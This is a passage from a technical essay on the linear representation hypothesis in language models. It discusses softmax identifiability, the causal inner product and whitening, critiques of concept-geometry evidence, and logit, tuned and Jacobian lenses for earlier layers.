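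Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler measure, the root of the mean squared distance between two models' lists of logits, after centring each list at zero. A small logit distance guarantees a high canonical correlation, though the guarantee weakens if the logits vary little in some direction. They also asked when a small KL divergence ensures a small logit distance. If no probability in either model falls below τ, the squared logit distance is at most

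4 (log τ)² / τ × KL divergence

When τ is one in a billion, the bound multiplies the KL divergence by about 1.7 trillion, which makes the bound useless in practice. The paper shows that the dependence on τ can't be improved much.

This matters because the cross-entropy loss controls KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues tested this in distillation, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher's predictions. Students that minimised the KL divergence often failed to preserve the teacher's linear structure. On one set of images, a linear classifier could not separate some attributes in the student's vectors that it could separate in the teacher's. Students that minimised a version of the logit distance preserved the attributes much better. These experiments used synthetic data and images, so they don't show how often language models lose concepts this way.

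### The softmax bottleneck

Trained models would be more likely to agree exactly if they all matched the true probabilities of text, but *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason why they might not be able to. The true log-probabilities form the table described earlier, with a row for every text and a column for every token. A model's logits form a table of the same shape, whose rank is at most d because every entry is a dot product of d-dimensional vectors. The softmax ignores a constant added to a whole row, but adding such constants changes the rank by at most one. If the true table has a rank above d + 1, the model must therefore give wrong probabilities after at least one text, however powerful the network that computes f(x).

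In a one-dimensional model with three tokens, let "king" be at −1, "monarch" at 0 and "queen" at 1. In a context represented by the number f, their logits are −f, 0 and f. The model can make "king" or "queen" the most likely word, but never "monarch", because one of the others always has a logit at least as high.

Yang and colleagues could not measure the rank for real language, since nobody has the true table. They conjecture that it is high, because the probability of a word can depend on the context in many subtle ways. As evidence, they replaced the softmax with a weighted average of several softmaxes, which removes the limit on rank. On a standard collection of news text, this reduced perplexity (e to the power of the average loss) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. Those networks had a few hundred dimensions, and the limit is looser for models with thousands. Under an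 average of softmaxes, the log-odds are also no longer linear in a single context vector, and all the arguments here depend on that linearity.

*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) calculates that a model with a large vocabulary needs at least 2k dimensions to represent every next-token distribution in which k tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible.

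This is because each set of k tokens needs a context vector that gives them equal logits and every other token a lower one. The k unembedding vectors must therefore form a corner, edge or face of the smallest convex shape containing all the unembedding vectors. For k = 1, a polygon in the plane is enough, because each token can have its own corner. For k = 2, an edge must join every pair of corners. With five or more corners, this is impossible in three dimensions but possible in four.

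By this count, LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions are enough for sets of up to 2,048 tokens. But Zucchet and colleagues assume here that the network can produce any context vector it needs. When they allow for small errors in the context vectors, their construction needs more dimensions, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size divided by k.

The two limits are compatible even though 2k dimensions may be far fewer than the rank of the true table. The logit for an impossible token can take any very negative value, which gives the model a lot of freedom. Yang and colleagues instead assume that every true probability is positive, so each logit has one correct value, up to a constant shared across its row.

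### Limited dimensions and zero probabilities

If two models both matched the true distribution, they would be distribution-equivalent, and Theorem 5 would apply. With too few dimensions, each model can only approximate the distribution, and separate training runs may arrive at different approximations. Models of different widths can't be equivalent if each uses all its dimensions, because their effective complexities differ. The theorems also require a shared vocabulary, which rules out many comparisons between models from different companies. Marconato and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that a similar result holds for the tokens two vocabularies share.

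A different problem arises when a token has zero probability after some text. The loss can then always fall further as the vectors grow, as in Jiang and colleagues' argument about gradient descent, so there is no best model for two training runs to reach. In the example of the two squares, both models approach the same predictions as c increases, with a probability of 1 for the expected word, but their vectors never become linearly related. Identifiability holds for equal predictions at any finite c, but it doesn't cover this shared limit.

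Neither problem affects Park and colleagues' measurement theorem, because it concerns the probabilities the model assigns, whether or not they are accurate. The log-posterior theorem is more vulnerable because it assumes that the model's probabilities are the true ones. The model therefore needs enough dimensions to match them, and zero probabilities make some of the theorem's terms infinite, as in the wedding example. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, a shortage of dimensions may even have helped align the concept differences. If the same happens in language models, their shared directions come partly from compression, and the concept differences could be less aligned in a wider model with more accurate predictions.

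## Whether unrelated concepts must be at right angles

Gender and language can vary independently, but their directions need not be perpendicular. As we saw earlier, the angle between them can differ between two models with identical predictions. In this example, the second model adds each word vector's second coordinate to its first. To keep the predictions the same, it subtracts each context vector's first coordinate from its second, so the context vector (1, 3) becomes (1, 2).

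| | First model | Second model | Logit in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| queen | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| roi | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | 6 |
| reine | (2, 2) | (4, 2) | 8 |

The gender difference is (2, 0) in both models. The language difference is (0, 2) in the first and (2, 2) in the second, so the angle between the two concepts is 90 degrees in the first model and 45 degrees in the second. Both models make the same predictions, so their training loss is the same despite the different angles.

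Steering doesn't require this right angle either. A vector that changes only gender must have a zero dot product with the language difference, and (1, 0) does in the first model, as does (1, −1) in the second. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* sorts versions of the hypothesis by which representations they treat as the same. A claim about the angle between two concepts treats these two models as different, so anyone making it needs a reason to prefer one of them.

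### An inner product that makes them perpendicular

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors, and it determines lengths and angles. The dot product is one example, and the others have the form uᵀMw, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists. Park and colleagues choose M so that the directions of any two causally separable concepts have an inner product of zero. They call any inner product that meets this requirement a causal inner product.

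Under this rule, unrelated concepts are perpendicular by definition. It is also not surprising that some M achieves this for a given list of concepts, because for any set of linearly independent directions, some inner product makes them all perpendicular. LLaMA-2 has 4,096 dimensions, so even thousands of meaningless directions can be linearly independent and made perpendicular in this way.

The definition is useful because it connects reading a concept with changing it. If u is the gender direction, Mu has a positive dot product with u and a zero dot product with the direction of every separable concept. As we saw earlier, these dot products identify the steering vector v if there are enough separable concepts. So v equals Mu up to length, and we can compute steering vectors from lists of words. M is the fixed linear map that Park and colleagues used to turn "king" into "queen".

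### Estimating the inner product from the vocabulary

Finding M directly would take thousands of known concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that the readings v·g(y) for two separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, if we draw a token uniformly at random, learning that it is French should tell us little about whether it is male or female.

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Take as many mutually separable concepts as there are dimensions, scale their directions to length 1 under M, and make them the columns of a matrix G. Because these directions are perpendicular under M,

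GᵀMG = I, so M = (GGᵀ)⁻¹

The steering vectors are the columns of MG, and their readings are uncorrelated, so GᵀMΣMG is a diagonal matrix. Substituting for M and inverting gives

GᵀΣ⁻¹G = D

where D is another diagonal matrix with positive entries. The concept directions are therefore also perpendicular under Σ⁻¹, which we can compute from the unembedding vectors alone. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing D. They set it to the identity, which makes M equal to Σ⁻¹. A different D would change the lengths of these directions but not the right angles between them.

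Whitening multiplies every unembedding vector by Σ^(−1/2), which has the same effect as using this inner product. It gives the token vectors the same variance in every direction. In the second model of the example, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and Σ⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The inner product of (2, 0) and (2, 2) is then zero, so whitening restores the right angle.

This works because the toy vocabulary contains each combination of gender and language exactly once. Without "reine", the angle after whitening would be 60 degrees. Real vocabularies have such gaps, as with "princess" in LLaMA-2. Weighting tokens by how often they occur would give a different covariance and, in general, different angles. Each covariance gives the same angles across all equivalent models that meet the diversity condition, so agreement between models doesn't show which one to use.

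### The heatmap of 27 concepts

Park and colleagues computed the inner products between all 351 pairs of their 27 concepts in LLaMA-2. Most were close to zero. The exceptions were mainly among the ten concepts derived from verbs and among the four language pairs. Capitalisation also had inner products further from zero with every language pair except French to Spanish. They suggest that this is because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, while English and German each have their own.

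In LLaMA-2, most separable concepts were already nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, which surprised Park and colleagues. Whitening still helped by making the large dot products between the frequent-to-infrequent word direction and many unrelated concepts much smaller. English to French had little overlap with the other language pairs before whitening, but afterwards it overlapped with the two that also involve French. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, only the whitened dot product gave a sensible pattern.

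Park and colleagues also checked their assumption about the vocabulary. Across all 32,000 tokens, the readings were uncorrelated for a separable pair of concepts and correlated for a non-separable pair. But when v is Σ⁻¹u, the covariance of two readings is uᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹w, which simplifies to uᵀΣ⁻¹w. The heatmap already shows this number, so the check adds no independent evidence.

### A derivation from hidden concepts

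Jiang and colleagues try to derive the right angles from their model of hidden yes-or-no concepts. Their Theorem 7 concerns two concepts that are separated in the graph of dependencies. Take gender and royalty, and suppose that every combination of values has a positive probability and that the model predicts correctly. The theorem then says that

(g(queen) − g(king))·(f(royal) − f(open)) = 0

where f(open) is the vector of a context that leaves royalty open and f(royal) is the vector of the same context with royalty fixed. Both contexts leave gender open. The equation holds because the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are the same in the two contexts.

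Jiang and colleagues derive this equality from the graph, but the graph isn't needed. Fixing royalty rules out "man" and "woman" and divides the probabilities of "king" and "queen" by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. In the earlier example with the long-reigning queen, gender depends strongly on royalty, yet the log-odds are 2.20 in both contexts. Theorem 7 therefore also holds for related concepts and can't explain why unrelated ones should be special.

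The theorem also relates a token difference to a context difference, rather than to another token difference. To relate two token differences, Corollary 8 adds the premise of matched representations. This means that for each concept, all the token and context differences point in one direction. Applying Theorem 7 to "king" and "queen" shows that the gender direction is perpendicular to f(royal) − f(open). Applying it to "man" and "woman" shows that the same direction is perpendicular to f(common) − f(open). The gender direction is therefore also perpendicular to the difference between these two vectors, f(royal) − f(common). If that difference is parallel to g(king) − g(man), the token differences for gender and royalty are perpendicular.

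This premise doesn't follow from the predictions. A linear map like the one at the start of this section preserves every dot product between a context vector and a token difference, so Theorem 7 still holds. But the map can turn a context difference away from the matching token difference. Jiang and colleagues rely on gradient descent to align the two, but in LLaMA-2 the average cosine for matching Winograd pairs was only 0.042. They list imperfect matching as one reason the result may fail in language models.

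In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, the directions of different concepts were nearly perpendicular when there were enough dimensions, whether or not the concepts were separated in the graph. They suggest this happens because learning the zero probabilities makes the vectors long. The dot products between different concepts often have to stay small, which for long vectors means a cosine near zero. Chance doesn't explain these near-right angles, because the basic simulations used at most seven dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.38. But the results don't support the idea that perpendicular directions indicate unrelated concepts, since the directions of dependent concepts were nearly perpendicular too.

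### Categories and their subcategories

Park's paper on hierarchical concepts represents a concept with no natural opposite, such as being an animal, as a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. In the whitened space, the animal vector has the same positive dot product with every animal word and a dot product of zero with every other word.

This definition leads to right angles between levels of a hierarchy. "Dog" and "robin" have the same dot product with the animal vector, so the animal vector is perpendicular to the difference between them. If that difference lies along the contrast between mammals and birds, the animal vector is perpendicular to that contrast too. Similarly, it is perpendicular to the mammal vector minus the animal vector. Moving along this direction, which distinguishes mammals from other animals, therefore doesn't change how strongly a word reads as an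 animal.

A category with several values, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, has a vector for each value. These vectors are the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides. If they are in general position, the shape is a simplex, such as a triangle for three values or a tetrahedron for four.

The paper took its test categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words into hierarchies. It estimated each vector with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates one group of points from others. Plots of the animal words in the plane of the animal and mammal vectors showed the expected right angles, and the categories formed simplices.

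### Random categories give the same picture

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with five groups of about a hundred unrelated words each. One group included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". With the original code and settings, even these groups gave right angles and simplices. The animal categories also gave them when a random matrix replaced the trained unembedding vectors.

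To explain this, they first consider a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening can then make all the token vectors perpendicular and equally long. Suppose the vocabulary is the letters a to f, and we invent a category that contains a, b and c. The average of those three vectors has a dot product of 1/3 with each of them and 0 with the other letters, as the definition requires. Its dot product with itself is also 1/3, so if we subtract the average from the vector for a, the result is perpendicular to the average. The hierarchy is therefore perpendicular even though we invented the category.

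Real models have more tokens than dimensions, but whitening still has much of this effect. It gives the token vectors a variance of 1 in every direction, so their squared projections onto any direction average 1, while their squared lengths average the number of dimensions. In LLaMA-2, which has 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between a token vector and any direction is therefore 1/√4,096, the 0.016 mentioned earlier. This holds for any unembedding matrix, trained or not, as long as the lengths don't vary too much. In Gemma 2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, the typical cosine is 0.022. Golechha and colleagues argue that inner products would have to be clearly smaller than this to count as evidence of structure.

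A high-dimensional space can also hold many nearly perpendicular directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) uses random constructions of such directions to show that the number of features a model can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons. The simplices are even less informative, because any few vectors in general position form one.

Golechha and colleagues also object that the vectors for joy and sadness came out perpendicular although the emotions are opposites. This objection is less convincing, because the definition requires the sadness vector to have a dot product of zero with words that don't express sadness, including joyful ones. The opposition would appear in the difference between the two vectors, which one could use to steer from one emotion to the other.

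Another problem with the original plots, raised by a reader commenting on the criticism, is that mammal words help determine both the animal and mammal vectors, so they are bound to lie on the positive side of both axes. The reader asks why anyone would expect the plots to look different.

The criticism also applies to the 2023 heatmap. Its color scale is marked in steps of 0.2, so readers can't tell by eye whether the typical value between separable concepts is above or below 0.016. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* nevertheless treats it as an empirical finding that separable concepts, such as gender and translation, are orthogonal to each other. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) takes a near-zero inner product as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable, but groups like "toaster" and "penguin" could pass the same test.

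The blocks in the heatmap seem more meaningful, but shared words could produce some of them. Suppose every token had an independent random vector. If the same verbs appeared in both lists, the directions from "add" to "adds" and from "add" to "adding" would have a cosine of about 0.5, because both differences subtract the vector for "add". Park and colleagues' lists do share verbs. If their language lists also had French words in common, the same effect would connect English to French with French to German but not with German to Spanish, which is the pattern that appeared after whitening.

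### Categories without angles

Xiong's lattice account depends less on angles. An object has an attribute, such as "can fly", when its projection exceeds a threshold. The objects with that attribute therefore lie in a half-space, the part of the space on one side of a flat boundary, and a concept is the intersection of the half-spaces for its attributes. A linear map moves the boundaries but keeps the same objects on each side, so the account doesn't need unrelated attributes to be perpendicular.

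Adding attributes makes a concept's region smaller. The meet of two concepts is the region where all the attributes of both hold. Their join is the smallest concept that includes both, so it keeps only the attributes they share. The join of birds and bats, for example, would keep "can fly" but not "has feathers".

Xiong tested this on WordNet, using GPT-4o to label which objects have which attributes. The method estimated each direction and threshold from a training set and predicted the attributes from the model's vectors. The first three score columns show how accurate these predictions were for LLaMA-3.1-8B, and the last shows how well the resulting attribute profiles predicted which concepts include which others. All scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.

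| Domain | Objects | Attributes | Random directions | Group averages | Fitted directions | Inclusion, fitted directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 45.3 | 63.7 | 82.5 | 77.1 |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 47.3 | 63.3 | 82.4 | 70.4 |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 46.4 | 68.1 | 80.1 | 75.4 |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 48.6 | 63.9 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 50.1 | 68.4 | 75.0 | 69.6 |

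In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost certainly separate 7,342 points in general position even if their labels are random, but it would not predict the labels of new objects. If the table's scores are for objects outside the training set, they are better evidence of meaningful directions than right angles are, although close relatives, such as two breeds of dog, may be divided between the training and test sets.

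The evidence for meets and joins is weaker. Xiong's operators ranked the correct WordNet concepts higher than the baselines did, but some of the examples are odd. The top results for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" include "pony", "stallion" and "foal", none of which is a zebra. This may be partly because of the formula, which gives the meet the smaller of the two concepts' projections for each attribute. The meet should have every attribute that either concept has, so the larger projection would make more sense. Using the smaller one describes what the two concepts have in common, which is closer to a join.

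### Controls that would separate meaning from chance

One could test the heatmap by shuffling the unembedding vectors among LLaMA-2's tokens and repeating the analysis with the same word lists. Shuffling keeps the covariance, the number of pairs and the shared words, but removes any relation between a vector and its word's meaning. If the blocks remained, shared words would explain them. If the inner products between separable concepts were no smaller with the real vectors than with the shuffled ones, those right angles would not be evidence of learned structure.

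A second control would use related concepts with no words in common. For example, one could compute the English-to-French and French-to-German directions from word lists that share no French word. The cosine should be near zero if chance explains the right angles, but the directions should clearly overlap if the semantic account is correct. This would be a stronger test than finding more right angles, because the two explanations lead to different predictions here.

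For categories, researchers could estimate a vector from half of the words and test it on the rest. Held-out animal words should score higher on an animal vector than words that aren't animals. If the vector is instead estimated from an arbitrary set such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", there is no reason to expect a held-out word from that set, such as "cactus", to score highly, even if the vector is perpendicular to every vector it should be.

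## Whether an argument about the last layer reaches earlier layers

The softmax theorems concern only f(x), while most research on concept directions studies the residual stream in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues point out that citing the theorems to support claims about those layers goes beyond what the proofs establish.

The proofs stop at the last layer because predictions constrain the vectors at earlier layers much less. Let h be the residual stream vector at an earlier layer and F be all the later layers, so that f(x) = F(h). (Later attention layers also take in vectors from other positions, but this doesn't affect the point.) We could rearrange the vectors h in any way that loses no information, such as bending a straight line of them into a spiral. If the later layers began by undoing the rearrangement, every prediction would stay the same. Only dot products and a softmax follow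 the vectors f(x), so under the diversity condition, equal predictions determine them up to multiplication by a matrix.

An argument that uses only the model's predictions therefore can't show that a concept is linear in h without a further premise about the later layers. A real transformer can't undo every rearrangement of h in a few layers, but that limit comes from its architecture, not from the softmax.

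### A concept that only a later layer makes linear

Suppose a model has read a short restaurant review and must complete "Overall, the review is" with "positive" or "negative". An earlier layer has stored two bits. The first, a, is 1 if the review contains "good" and −1 if it contains "bad". The second, b, is 1 if the review contains "not" and −1 otherwise. A later layer then writes a third coordinate:

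z = 1 − max(0, a + b) − max(0, −a − b)

Two neurons of an ordinary feed-forward network can compute a result that is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1, and −1 otherwise. Let g(positive) − g(negative) be (0, 0, 4).

| Review | Earlier vector | Final vector | Log-odds of "positive" against "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The food was good" | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 1) | 4 |
| "The food was not good" | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, −1) | −4 |
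| "The food was bad" | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, −1, −1) | −4 |
| "The food was not bad" | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 1) | 4 |

Sentiment is perfectly linear at the output. If other pairs, such as "yes" and "no", differ along the same axis, the premise of the measurement theorem holds as well. But no linear probe can classify all four reviews correctly from the earlier vectors. A probe computes w·h + c for some direction w and constant c. Since a and b each add up to zero over the two positive reviews, the probe's values for those reviews add up to 2c. Its values for the two negative reviews also add up to 2c. Because 2c can't be both positive and negative, the probe can't give positive values for both positive reviews and negative values for both negative ones, so it classifies at most three of the four correctly.

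The later layer gives sentiment a direction, but it also stops the differences between the vectors for "good" and "bad" from being parallel. In the earlier vectors, changing "bad" to "good" adds (2, 0, 0) whether or not the review contains "not". In the final vectors, the same change adds (2, 0, 2) without "not" and (2, 0, −2) with it, and these two differences are at right angles.

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the unembedding. In some runs, this network was about 95 per cent accurate, while a linear probe on the same vectors was about 20 per cent accurate. In other runs, the representations of the numbers formed a circle and the probe succeeded. A nonlinear component can therefore use either arrangement, and most vectors inside a transformer are read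 by nonlinear components.

An example from Othello is even closer to the two bits. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the game, where probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, but probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99 per cent. A piece is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player about to move is white. Color therefore combines ownership and turn in the same way as sentiment in the reviews combines its two features, and a linear probe should struggle with it if the network stores ownership and turn as separate directions.

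### The final normalisation

Even the last vector in the residual stream is not yet f(x). The LLaMA models, for example, first apply root-mean-square normalisation, which divides the vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries. They then multiply each coordinate by a learned number, which we can treat as part of the unembedding vectors.

For the vector (3, 4) the root mean square is 3.54, so the normalised vector is (0.85, 1.13). If the last layer adds (0, 4), the sum is (3, 8), its root mean square is 6.04 and the normalised vector is (0.50, 1.32). The first coordinate has fallen from 0.85 to 0.50 although the layer added nothing to it. (The final vectors of the four reviews all have a root mean square of 1, so normalisation leaves them as they are.)

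If h is now the last residual stream vector, rms(h) its root mean square and w an unembedding difference, the log-odds are

h·w / rms(h)

Dividing by rms(h) never changes the sign of the log-odds, so a probe for which of two tokens is more likely works equally well before and after normalisation. The division does change their size, so the log-odds exceed 2 only when h·w exceeds 2 rms(h), and the boundary of that region is curved. Layer normalisation, which also adds a learned shift, can change the sign too.

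Steering also has different effects before and after normalisation. The intervention theorem covers a steering vector added between the normalisation and the unembedding, where each extra unit of the vector shifts the log-odds by the same amount. If we instead add 4 to the first coordinate of (3, 4) before normalisation, the normalised coordinate rises from 0.85 to 1.23. Another 4 raises it only to 1.33, and no amount can raise it past 1.41. All normalised vectors in this example have length 1.41, so adding a vector after normalisation usually gives an f(x) that no residual stream vector could have produced.

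### The direct path to the logits

Residual connections seem to offer a way back to earlier layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write a model's output as the normalised sum of an earlier vector h and all the later updates, multiplied by the unembedding matrix. Before normalisation, the score that decides between two tokens is then

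h·w + (sum of the later updates)·w

The first term is linear in h. Every layer can therefore write straight into the coordinates that the unembedding vectors read.

This gives some support to steering, because adding v to h also adds v to the final sum, along with any change in the later updates. It gives little support to reading. For all four reviews, the first term is zero because the third coordinate of the earlier vector is zero, and the later update contributes all of the log-odds. The first term can also be large without affecting the output. If the earlier layer wrote 3 into the third coordinate for every review that contains "good", and a later layer subtracted it again, the first term would be 12 for those reviews and 0 for the others.

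At an earlier layer, h·w gives the model's log-odds, up to a constant and the scale, only if the later layers' updates add the same amount to it for every text. Some other direction can give the log-odds only if the component of those updates along w is linear in h. Residual connections don't guarantee either condition.

### Decoding earlier layers with the output layer

One can test the first of these conditions by leaving out the later updates and computing the output directly from h. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist did this in 2020 and called the method the logit lens. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to h. *U-Space* (2026) notes that this treats the skipped layers as the identity. On GPT-2, the resulting predictions approached the model's final prediction fairly steadily from layer to layer.

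The logit lens, which applies the output unembedding to earlier layers, does not work in general, so it does not show that concept directions at the output are also concept directions in earlier layers. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's most likely token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In their example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. It was also biased towards some tokens. When token probabilities were averaged over many texts, the KL divergence between the lens's predictions and the final ones was 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters.

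They trace the failures to two causes. Later layers may add a vector whose average is far from zero, so omitting it gives the output layer unfamiliar input. The coordinates also change gradually with depth. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the covariance matrices of two layers' vectors were less alike the further apart the layers were, and they often changed sharply at the final layer.

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects for both. It replaces h with Ah + b before normalisation, with a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer. They train A and b to minimise the KL divergence of the decoded distribution from the model's final one, and leave the model unchanged. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity and much less bias than the logit lens.

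If the tuned lens were exact, it would carry the softmax theorems back to the earlier layer. The score between two tokens would be

(Ah + b)·w = h·(Aᵀw) + b·w

so Aᵀw would be a direction for reading it from h. If "king"–"queen" and "man"–"woman" have parallel differences at the output, multiplying both by Aᵀ keeps them parallel. But the exactness of a single affine map is the very premise we are looking for. In the review example, and without normalisation, the best affine map gives "positive" and "negative" equal probability after all four texts, although the model itself is 98 per cent sure each time. For real models, the tuned lens becomes less accurate towards the early layers. A small average KL divergence also says little about pairs of unlikely tokens, as with the two squares of words that had nearly the same predictions but different geometry.

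A decoder could also pick up information that the model doesn't use. To check this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that most affect the tuned lens and removed each one from the model's vectors by setting its component to the average. At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia, the effect on the lens and the effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. In a smaller Pythia, they replaced the components along the ten most important directions with those from another text. The resulting changes in the lens's output and the model's output were more alike at later layers. These experiments suggest that the directions found with the lens affect the model's predictions, but they don't show that any of them corresponds to a concept a person would name.

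According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), critics object that training a lens to match the final output makes it correlational. When a model has to work out an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to produce the final answer instead of that step. A lens can do this if an earlier vector contains clues to the answer that the model has not yet combined.

### Linear behaviour around a given text

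Instead of training a lens, we can use the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the final vector with respect to h. For any smooth network, a small enough change δ in h changes the final vector by approximately Jδ. For concept directions, it matters whether the same J gives a good approximation for different texts.

In the reviews, −ab equals z for all four texts and is easier to differentiate. Its derivative is −b with respect to a and −a with respect to b.

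| Review | Response of sentiment to (a, b) |
|---|---|
| "good" | (1, −1) |
| "not good" | (−1, −1) |
| "bad" | (1, 1) |
| "not bad" | (−1, 1) |

Sentiment has a clear direction near each text, but the directions differ, and their average is (0, 0). Steering by adding (−2, 0) makes the sentiment of "good" negative and the sentiment of "not good" positive.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) decomposes the computation of the predicted vector in Llama 3.2 3B, a Meta model with about 3 billion parameters. It uses a "detached" Jacobian, which holds quantities such as attention weights at their values for the given text, so that the remaining computation is linear. We can do the same with −ab by holding b fixed, and the result is exact for each review. An exact match for one text is not evidence of a direction that many texts share, because for any function and any single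 nonzero input, some matrix turns that input into the output.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* announced the Jacobian lens, a method for finding the shared part, in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the method, which computes the Jacobian of the final residual stream, at the current position and all later ones, with respect to h. The Jacobian is then averaged over positions and over one thousand prompts that resemble training text. To decode a vector from an earlier layer, the lens multiplies it by the average Jacobian and applies the usual normalisation and unembedding. The logit lens is the special case in which the average Jacobian is the identity matrix.

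Multiplying the transpose of the average Jacobian by g(y) gives a direction for token y at the earlier layer. This direction measures how, on average over contexts, a change in h would affect the chance that the model produces y now or later in the text. It therefore covers more than the softmax theorems, which concern the log-odds of the next token.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, these readouts were mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the layers. They then showed words for what the model was working on, and in the last few layers they switched to the predicted next token. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts the most informative range at about 38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth. The readouts looked similar when the experimenters changed the number of contexts or counted only effects on the current token. This is good evidence that the responses in the middle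 layers have a substantial part in common, because the average would have shown nothing if they had cancelled as they do in the reviews.

This evidence is limited because averaging the Jacobians over texts cancels any effect that depends on how a concept combines with its context, so the method can miss a concept that the model represents nonlinearly. The method also produces a direction for every token whether or not the later layers are close to linear, as long as those layers are differentiable. One could test whether they are close to linear by measuring how much the Jacobians for individual texts vary around their average, and how far h can move before the linear prediction fails.

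### Linear readers and preserved distances

Another argument starts from the matrices through which later components read the residual stream. Saurez and colleagues call a feature communicable if a linear map can recover its value from the model's vectors, and they prove that the relevant part of the vectors then lies in the same subspace in every context. But this definition already assumes that the feature is linearly readable. The architecture doesn't guarantee that for every concept, because a feed-forward network applies a nonlinear function after its first matrix. In the reviews, the later layer reads a + b through a matrix, so a + b must lie along a direction, but sentiment doesn't have to. At most, the argument explains why the quantities that a component takes in are linear. Showing that a particular concept is one of these quantities requires a further premise, which the softmax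 doesn't provide.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, instead assume that the layers after h stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. If training also determines a network's outputs, then two trained networks have nearly the same vectors h, apart from a rotation, a reflection or a shift. The maximum error is proportional to √(2L + L²), so the match is exact at L = 0. The bound loosens quickly as L grows, and the square root is already 0.32 at L = 0.05.

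This extends identifiability to earlier layers, but it only shows that two networks have similar representations. If a concept lies on a curve in one network, it lies on nearly the same curve in the other. Linearity at the output also doesn't imply linearity in an earlier layer, even if distances are roughly preserved between the two. In the reviews, distances between the final vectors are never shorter than those between the earlier ones and at most 41 per cent longer, yet sentiment is linear only in the final vectors.

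Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their condition on distances is hard to test. Their most direct test used small autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild their input, on images of handwritten digits. As predicted, pairs of networks agreed better when their later layers distorted distances less. They also compared two separately trained copies of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. After the best linear map between the copies, the average error was about 13 per cent of the diameter of the set of vectors. That comparison tests Roeder and colleagues' theorem about the last layer, so it doesn't show that the condition on distances holds inside a language model.

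### How training aligns a hidden layer

Yang and colleagues analyse a hidden layer directly, rather than working backwards from the output, in their small linear network that learns shape and color. The interaction between the two concepts separates red squares and blue circles from red circles and blue squares, the same kind of combination as sentiment in the reviews. If ν is the strength of this interaction relative to that of shape in the hidden vectors at some point in training, the cosine between the shape differences for red and blue objects is (1 − ν) / (1 + ν).

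Their equation for training explains why this cosine can rise and then fall. The cosine rises as long as the ratio of interaction to shape in the inputs, multiplied by the same ratio in the network's remaining errors, is below 1. At the start, the errors resemble the targets. If shape dominates, the network learns it first and the cosine rises. Interaction then makes up a growing share of the remaining errors, so the product can exceed 1, and the cosine falls towards its final value.

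The cosine affects how well a probe trained on one kind of text works on another. Yang and colleagues derive an approximate error rate for a shape probe trained on red objects and tested on blue ones. If the average blue square and the average blue circle are four standard deviations apart, the error is 2.3 per cent at a cosine of 1, 11.5 per cent at 0.6 and 50 per cent at 0.

Yang and colleagues also find that the directions align better in deeper linear networks. For two common nonlinear functions, they prove that the directions in very wide networks are less well aligned just after the function than just before it. They report the same pattern in the language model Gemma 4 and the image model DINOv3, where removing nonlinearities made probes generalise better.

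This theory doesn't use the softmax, because its network minimises squared error. Shared concept directions can therefore arise without the softmax step that the log-odds arguments depend on. It is less clear how well the results apply to a transformer trained on next-token prediction, since the exact theory covers only two concepts and assumes that the output weights are always optimal for the current hidden vectors.

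### How a model can learn a direction for truth

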